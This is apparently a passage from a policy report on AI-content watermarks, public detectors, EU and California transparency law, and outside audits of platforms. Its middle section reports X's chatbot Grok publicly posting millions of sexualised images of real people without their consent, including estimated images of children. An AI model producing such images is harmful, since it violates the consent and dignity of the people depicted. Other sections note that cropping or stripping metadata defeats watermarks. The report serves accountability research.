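If a company gave each of a million customers a separate key and tested a text against all of them at a 1% false positive rate, about 10,000 keys would match by chance. To keep the chance of any false match to 1%, the company would have to lower the rate for each key to about one in 100 million. In the earlier example, this would raise the necessary score from 2.33 to about 5.6 and the number of word choices from 136 to almost 790, so identifying the customer would take nearly six times as much text as detecting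 the model.

Per-user marks would also expose people with good reasons to write anonymously, such as whistleblowers. The Code encourages developers to keep private information out of the provenance metadata they attach to files.

### What the public detectors cover

By autumn 2026, several large developers had opened detectors for their own marks:

| Developer | Content the public can check | Signals |
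|---|---|---|
| Google | Images, audio, video | SynthID watermark, Content Credentials |
| OpenAI | Images, audio, PDFs | SynthID watermark (not in PDFs), Content Credentials |
| Meta | Images, audio, video | Content Seal watermark |
| TikTok (preview) | Images, video | Invisible watermarks, Content Credentials |
| Anthropic | Files such as PNGs and JPEGs | Content Credentials |

OpenAI adopted Google's SynthID for images in May 2026 and for audio in July. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) also lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as partners. But OpenAI's page still recognises only OpenAI's content. According to EBU Spotlight, TikTok's preview covers content from several apps owned by its parent company, ByteDance, including CapCut and Dreamina.

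Ordinary handling can defeat these tools. EBU Spotlight found that Google's detector missed a Google AI image after someone photographed it on a screen. In July 2026, Reuters tested Meta's detector on 40 pictures from Meta's new generator, Muse Image. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes* reports that the tool recognised all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between about a third and a half of their original size.

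Meta's detector missed 22 of the cropped pictures, and with so small a sample, the true miss rate for such crops could be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. Meta replied that the detector was a preview and that the watermark would survive common edits but might be lost after heavy cropping. Yet its website had said that the tool could identify cropped images. People often crop pictures this much before posting them, so a negative result was weak evidence that an image had not come from Meta.

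In August, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS ran a broader test of 13 companies. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Among those that did, only one company's tool identified every image from its own generator.

The public cannot check text for Anthropic's or OpenAI's watermarks, because Anthropic's detector is in private preview and OpenAI's is open only to approved institutions. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that supported models mark text worldwide, although several older ones may not do so reliably if a developer changes certain settings. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text only in the EU, and marks text from its API only if the customer turns the watermark on. An essay written with ChatGPT in Chicago would therefore normally carry no watermark.

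### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their outputs in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as generated or altered by AI. The marking and detection must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

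The Code, published on 10 June, turns these general words into specific commitments. Images, audio and video normally need both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and very short text is exempt. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Bontcheva has said that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts, and that the drafters discussed the threshold of 200 tokens (about 150 English words) with major providers.

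Signatories must also offer a free detector. Small providers may charge heavy users, but regulators, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational institutions and civil society organisations always get unlimited free checks. Companies may restrict text detectors to verified experts from such groups until the technology becomes more reliable.

OpenAI has signed the Code, but its published terms look narrower. Newsrooms and fact-checkers must apply to exceed its usage limits for images, audio and PDFs, with no guarantee of approval. For text, it accepts applications only from research, academic and similar institutions. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* defends a phased approach on the grounds that text watermarking is still an early technology with significant limitations. The Code does allow access controls, so an application form may be acceptable. Excluding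 fact-checkers and the media from text access altogether is harder to reconcile with the Code, and Anthropic accepts both groups in its preview.

Signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so a journalist should no longer have to try each company's tool in turn. They can adopt a standard way to pass queries between detectors, add a public "signpost" to content showing which detector to use, build a shared detector, or find a comparable solution.

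Forensic detection, which looks for traces that nobody added on purpose, remains optional because the drafters judged it too immature to meet the Act's requirements. But the Code sets no minimum detection rate for watermarks either. It lists cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing and translation among the changes that marks should survive, again as far as technically feasible. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test their systems against their own benchmarks, and they may choose whether to involve independent experts.

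Signing is voluntary. On 18 November the European Commission listed 103 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, Midjourney, ElevenLabs, Suno, TikTok, Adobe and Stability AI are not on the list. According to the Commission, Article 50 still applies to non-signatories that offer generative AI systems in the EU, but they have to convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate. A fact-checker who wants unlimited checks from Suno therefore cannot cite a signed commitment.

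The rules also rely on people looking for a detector. Article 50(5) requires clear information by the time someone first encounters the content, but people can't detect an invisible mark without running a check. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this "Machine-Only Transparency".

### California's law

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool. The tool must let people assess whether that system created or altered an image, video or recording, and must show any provenance data it finds about the system.

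This law reaches some companies missing from the Commission's list. Indicator included Midjourney, Suno and ElevenLabs in its test because estimates of web traffic put them above California's threshold. But the law's duties do not cover text. Soon after it took effect, TechInformed reported that legislators were already considering changes to several of the duties. Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that only state authorities can enforce the law, so a newsroom that finds no detector can complain but cannot sue under it.

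### Does a right of access end the dependence?

A developer that runs the only detector for its own watermark could falsely report a negative result to spare itself embarrassment. A newsroom that submits a file may also reveal to the developer what it is investigating.

Legal access reduces this dependence because outsiders can test the tool without relying on the developer's goodwill. Reuters and Indicator tested it by submitting images they had generated. Submitting old photographs would measure false positives. The Code also limits what signatories may do with submitted files and requires them to delete the files once the check is finished. Signatories must supply, on request, a digitally signed result with a hash of the file and the time of the check. If the detector later gives a different answer for the same file, the outsider can prove what it reported before. A company that withdraws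 its detector without a replacement must give it to the authorities so that they can still check older content.

Even with these safeguards, a company could make its detector ignore one embarrassing image, and tests on other images would not reveal this. There is no evidence that any company has done so, but a signed negative result could not rule it out. National authorities can demand access to a signatory's marking and detection systems, but a fact-checker has to rely on those authorities to inspect them.

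Outsiders would be more independent if they could run the detector themselves. The Code allows companies to publish a specification or downloadable software, but with an ordinary watermark this could expose the key or let attackers test their edits in private. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues propose a watermark that hides a digital signature in the text. The developer makes the signature with a private key, and anyone can verify it with a public one.

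To embed the signature, the model regenerates each short passage until it happens to encode the next part of the signature. If each passage encoded one bit, this would take two attempts on average. Nobody without the private key can forge the signature, although someone could destroy it by rewriting enough of the text. With such a scheme, outsiders would not need the developer's detector, but they would still depend on the developer to mark the text.

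### When nobody marks the output

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out the marking software, and the developer has no records of the output or the user. Signed metadata is also hard to secure, because software that signs files on a user's machine needs the signing key, and anyone who extracted the key could sign other files. The Code therefore relaxes, for local use, its rules on keeping keys secret.

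Article 50 applies to AI systems, so a company that offers an app built on an open model must mark the app's output. Slaughter and May explain that the first draft of the Code would also have placed firm duties on signatories that supply only the model. The final version only encourages them to build in watermarks. It requires most signatories to prohibit users from tampering with metadata marks, but for open-source releases a note in the documentation is enough. Slaughter and May consider it unclear who would be liable if someone strips the marks from a deepfake and spreads it.

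Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image models, and Mistral have signed the Code. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which also release open-weight models, are not on the Commission's list.

California's law also covers websites that offer a generative system's code or weights for download to people in the state, according to the National Law Review. Duties for these sites, large online platforms and makers of recording devices take effect during 2027 and 2028.

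The forensic methods that the Code leaves optional may provide the only technical evidence available for unmarked output from an open-weight model. But outsiders are at much less of a disadvantage with an open-weight model than with a closed one, because they can download the weights and generate as many samples for training a detector as the developer can.

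## Has outside detection changed what developers and platforms do?

Even an accurate detector does not by itself hold anyone to account. Outside detection amounts to oversight of a developer only if it passes four tests:

1. **Discovery:** outsiders find outputs that the developer did not report.
2. **Attribution:** they tie those outputs to a particular system.
3. **Proof:** their evidence survives a challenge.
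4. **Action:** someone with the power to change things does so.

The same tests can apply to a platform that promised to label AI content but did not. In the largest case of 2026, outsiders got a company to change its product, but they had little need for a detector.

### Counting Grok's images

X's chatbot Grok has a public account that answers users' requests. From late December 2025, many users asked it to undress people in photographs or put them in sexual poses, and the account posted the results publicly. In the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported that the account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

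The account showed where the images came from, so the only question was how many were sexualised. The *Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, made separate estimates:

| | *New York Times* | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 |
| Method | One AI model looked for women and another for sexual content; people checked a selection | AI-assisted analysis |
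| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the CCDH's raw counts. The CCDH classed 12,995 of the 20,000 images in its sample as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. It scaled these counts up to all 4.6 million images, which gave estimates of about 3 million sexualised images and about 23,000 sexualised images of children. Sampling error could move the first estimate by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children depends on far fewer images and could reasonably be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000.

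The definition matters more than the sampling. The CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, and neither method could establish whether each person was real or had consented. Later accounts sometimes omit these limits. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, although 23,000 is the middle of a range and the CCDH did not decide which images were illegal.

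The detection company Copyleaks had earlier found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Briefing*, a newsletter on digital deception. The CCDH's later total works out at about 190 a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative, but the size of the difference suggests that an early partial count may reveal little about the scale of a problem.

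X acted before the two large estimates appeared on 22 January. By 6 January, *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) had reported a backlash from governments around the world. X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January. The following week it said that nobody could use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Public images and early reports must have prompted these steps. Regulators learned how large the problem had been from the later estimates.

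The changes were incomplete. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also found that its app and website still let users make sexual content in private. Reuters found that Grok was still producing sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that had found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform.

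Regulators have moved slowly. The British regulator Ofcom opened a case against X on 12 January. According to Digital Policy Alert, it decided three weeks later that xAI, which made Grok, was outside its jurisdiction in that case, so it could pursue the platform but not the developer. It then audited Grok on X from accounts it controlled. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows the case still open in October, with no findings on Grok. Ofcom got X to fix a fault in its age checks, but says the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

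The European Commission's investigation was also undecided in early December. Vergnolle points out that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed under the EU's Digital Services Act assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X a "low risk item".

Outsiders therefore found what X's own reports had left out, and could attribute it with certainty. X and xAI did not respond to the *Times*'s request for comment, so the company neither confirmed nor disputed the estimates there. Action was quick on the public account but weaker elsewhere, and action by the two regulators was still pending after almost eleven months.

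### Penalties that depend on a published note

On 3 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, X announced that it would penalize users who posted AI-generated war videos without disclosing that they were made with AI. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, said these users would lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they did it again. X would identify the videos through Community Notes, or through metadata and other signals from AI tools, Social Media Today reported.

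Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, compared AI war fakes that had a visible note, which could trigger the penalty, with those whose note lacked the ratings to be shown. They used notes written up to the day before the announcement:

| | Posts with a visible note | Posts whose note lacked ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Notes found | 11 | At least 38 |
| Views of the posts | Over 36 million | 47 million |

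More than half of the views were on posts that the rule would probably have missed unless metadata revealed that they were AI-generated. A note without enough ratings can be wrong, so X has a reason not to punish people based on such a note. All the accounts with a visible note had a blue tick, which made them eligible to earn money from their posts.

Volunteers recognised these fakes from their content and from other people's research. Of the 49 notes, 21 cited a fact-checking website. Nobody had to identify the generator, because the penalty applies to whoever posts the video, so the rule puts no pressure on the company whose model made it.

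The early results were discouraging. Joe Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a disinformation research organisation, told AFP that the feeds he monitored were "still flooded" with AI content about the war. The News International's *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* reports that X did not respond when AFP asked how many accounts it had penalised. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the rule is rarely enforced or too weak. The rule also has large gaps. The Times of Israel's *X cracks down on AI-generated war footage as Iran misinformation runs rampant* notes that the rule does not affect users who earn nothing from X, and that Bier did not mention AI-generated photographs.

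Crowd notes have long had low coverage. ProPublica reviewed 2,000 debunked posts about the war between Israel and Hamas and found no note on about 80% of them. Indicator reported in September 2026 that crowd notes on Instagram covered 3% of the posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. A penalty that applies only after a post gets a note will miss most offenders if coverage is this low.

### Uploading AI content to test the labels

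An auditor can test whether a platform labels AI content by generating some, uploading it and checking for a label. The auditor knows the content is AI-generated, so no one can blame a poor result on a faulty detector.

In autumn 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or about a third. Pinterest labelled the highest share, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said labelling would improve.

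Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a second audit in March 2026, which used more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit.

The failures had identifiable causes. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from the standards body for news metadata, explains that Meta signals AI content with a field in the file's IPTC metadata. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. However, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all the content from OpenAI's models. Platforms can therefore label AI content reliably when they read the signal that the generator writes.

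Platforms sometimes remove the markers that identify content as AI-generated. The *Washington Post* uploaded one AI video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. According to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database, all eight removed the marker, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open.

Auditors can also examine other people's posts. AI Forensics looked at search results and found labels on about half of the AI imagery on TikTok and 23% on Instagram. These figures are closer to what users encounter, but the researchers had to judge which images were synthetic, and the Instagram figure comes from only 13 posts.

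These audits pass the tests of discovery, attribution and proof more clearly than any other case, because anyone can repeat them. Their effect is harder to establish. YouTube later began to label AI videos automatically, using Content Credentials and Google's SynthID watermark (The Next Web, *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*). The change addresses a weakness the audits had exposed, but YouTube may have planned it anyway, and new laws were about to require more transparency.

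Direct complaints about particular accounts have produced clearer results. Silverman and Mantzarlis report that Meta removed at least a dozen accounts after Indicator exposed AI-generated influencers that used fake photographs with celebrities to attract customers for synthetic explicit content. Removing a named account is much easier for a company than rebuilding its labelling system.

### AI text in American newspapers

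Outsiders usually have neither a revealing account nor a readable mark to help them identify AI-generated text in newspapers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* therefore used Pangram's detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The detector classified 5.2% as AI-generated and about another 4% as a mixture of human and AI writing.

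Local papers used AI more. The detector flagged 9.3% of articles in papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% in larger ones. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, it flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces but 0.7% of news articles. Prominent guest contributors wrote many of the flagged opinion pieces.

The researchers then read 200 flagged articles to see whether they disclosed any use of AI, and only seven did. The researchers could find no public policy on AI for 186 of the 200 newspapers in the sample. Two newspapers had banned AI use, so a correct flag at either would reveal a breach of its policy as well as a missing disclosure.

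The total of roughly 17,000 flagged articles is fairly robust. Pangram's false positive rate was 0.08% in an independent test, which would produce about 150 wrong flags in the whole collection. If GPTZero differed from Pangram as often across the collection as it did in the study's smaller comparison, it would also have flagged about 9% of the articles, though not all the same ones.

Verdicts on individual articles are much weaker, and the study explicitly makes no accusation against any journalist or outlet. This is fair to the journalists, but it also means the findings alone don't oblige any editor to answer for a particular article. The detector did not identify which company's model generated the text, so the study is a check on publishers but can't be used to hold a developer responsible.

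### Do labels and notes change what viewers believe?

Even a correct label achieves little if people ignore it. In April 2025, Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, showed 1,018 people in the Netherlands a social media post with an AI-generated picture and a false claim. One picture showed the Frisian Islands under water, and another showed refugees camping in a public park. Each person saw the post with an AI label, a fact-checkers' label, a community note or nothing. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how credible the picture was and how far they agreed with the claim:

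| | No label | AI label | Fact-check label | Community note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the picture | 3.72 | 3.50 | 3.46 | 3.33 |
| Agreement with the claim | 3.07 | 2.84 | 2.76 | 2.69 |

All the labels lowered the averages slightly, but the differences were not statistically significant. With about 250 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of a fifth of a point, but a large general effect is unlikely.

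Results differed by subject. For pictures about immigration, a community note significantly lowered agreement with the false claim, from 3.31 to 2.56. Notes reduced the pictures' credibility most among people with strong anti-immigration views, who might have been expected to resist correction. None of the labels worked for pictures about climate change. The immigration result is encouraging, but it comes from half the sample and needs repeating.

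Real labels may have less effect than those in the experiment. Participants had the post on their screen for at least 12 seconds, and every label also said that the claim was misleading. Platforms often say only that AI made the picture, and Weikmann and colleagues cite research suggesting that such labels reduce belief less. They also cite evidence that an AI label on accurate journalism can make readers doubt it, so a false match can discredit true information.

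Notes might still slow the spread of a post. Chrysidis and colleagues cite X's own early tests, in which people who saw a note on a misleading post were 25–34% less likely to like or repost it. A later study found no significant reduction in engagement after X introduced notes across the platform, probably because the notes appeared too late.

Labels could not have solved the Grok case, because the women in the pictures objected to being depicted that way without permission. Most viewers must have already known the images were fake, since they appeared on a chatbot's account, often below a request to make them.

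### Three views of where the effort should go

David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, concluded from Indicator's second audit that voluntary commitments by technology companies "cannot be taken seriously". Claire Wardle, a communication researcher at Cornell University, argues for regular audits because launching a system does not guarantee that it works. The case for outside checking is that a company decides what to measure about its own product, and risks embarrassment, lost users and legal trouble if it looks hard for harm the product causes. Outsiders have less reason to avoid bad news, and they can compare companies that would never audit each other.

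X's risk reports and the labelling audits strongly support this view. But in those cases, outsiders succeeded by counting public posts and uploading their own files. Where they had to infer the source from the content, as with war videos and newspaper articles, they put pressure on posters and publishers rather than on developers. The cases support independent checking more clearly than they support forensic detection.

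Others would start with marking content at the source. Brendan Quinn, managing director of IPTC, says that platforms already have the talent to adopt Content Credentials and lack only the will. Marking has a practical advantage because a platform can read marks automatically in millions of uploads without retraining a detector for each new generator. The perfect results for OpenAI's content on three platforms show how well marking can work.

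Marking content at the source fails easily when platforms discard the mark, as the *Washington Post* test showed. Someone making war propaganda can also remove the mark or choose a generator that adds none. Marking would have made no difference to the Grok images, because their source was already clear. People like Harris and Wardle still need to check, since only outside audits revealed that the promised labels were missing.

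Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argued at the end of 2025 that it would become more practical to verify real media than to detect fakes, for example with cameras that sign each picture as they take it. There are far fewer camera makers than people who can run a generator. A witness who wants to be believed also has a reason to keep the signature, while someone spreading a fake would want to remove any mark that identifies it.

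Signed recordings could help a journalist defend genuine war footage against claims that AI made it. They would not expose a real video with a false caption, which is a more common problem. In CONVEX, the collection of X posts with notes, about 60% of the image cases and 76% of the video cases were real media with a misleading description. Signatures would not have protected the people whose real photographs Grok altered, and they do not apply to newspaper articles.

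Il Sole 24 Ore adds that such a system works only for people who choose to use it, and that platforms often damage the metadata during upload. Mosseri's proposal would work on Instagram only if the platform, which labelled fewer AI images than any other in the March audit, became much better at preserving metadata. People might also distrust footage from witnesses with older phones because it has no signature.

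### What could corrupt the overseers

Detection companies have a financial interest in what they find. Copyleaks, which sells AI detection, published one of the first counts of Grok's images. Researchers from Pangram Labs helped write the newspaper study, which used Pangram's detector and quoted the company's own false positive rate of about 0.001%. The independent figure of 0.08% is about 80 times higher, though still too low to change the study's conclusion.

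A high count of AI-generated articles can persuade editors that they need a detector, just as Deezer's figures may persuade other music companies to license its tool. Once a newspaper becomes a customer, the detection company has a reason to report a lower count to avoid embarrassing it. Nothing in the newspaper study suggests that either incentive distorted the results. Its code and links to the articles are public, so a competitor can check for bias by running the same test.

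Volunteers can have political motives. Several of the 29 fact-checkers whom Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed said that users often flag posts out of allegiance rather than concern for accuracy. The interviews are not evidence that organised groups file false reports about AI content, but X's penalty gives such groups a reason to try, because a published note on an opponent's genuine war video could cost the opponent 90 days of income.

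Requiring agreement between raters who usually disagree makes such an attack harder. It also kept the 38 notes in Indicator's review from appearing. X could lower the requirement to catch more fakes, but that would also make it easier to punish someone with a false note. A quick check by professional fact-checkers before any penalty would be safer than relying on the vote or an unapproved note.

Professional fact-checking costs money, and much of the current system relies on unpaid work. Bozkurt and colleagues suggest that platforms support both volunteers and fact-checkers, but funding would make fact-checkers dependent on the companies they examine. Meta has already moved away from its fact-checking partnerships in the United States. When fact-checkers lose funding, volunteers also lose a source, since more than 40% of the notes in Indicator's review relied on a fact-checking site.

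Platforms can also make oversight impossible by cutting off data. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, into sexualised AI images on the platform. Elon Musk sued the CCDH in 2023 over how it collected data from X for a report on hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending when the CCDH published its count of Grok's images. A small organisation may decide that it cannot afford years in court, even to defend accurate findings.

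Governments can discourage researchers too. Silverman and Mantzarlis report that the US State Department restricted travel to the United States for five people who research disinformation or help regulate platforms. One of the officials involved later praised X's penalty for AI war videos, a penalty that depends on the kind of checking such researchers do.

A company can reduce outside scrutiny by fixing the part of a problem that outsiders can see. When X restricted Grok's public account, it greatly reduced the number of abusive images posted there. But the *Times* and the CCDH had made their estimates by collecting that account's posts, and they had no comparable way to count what users made in Grok's app. European rules on access to detectors do not fill this gap, because outsiders must already have a file to check where it came from.
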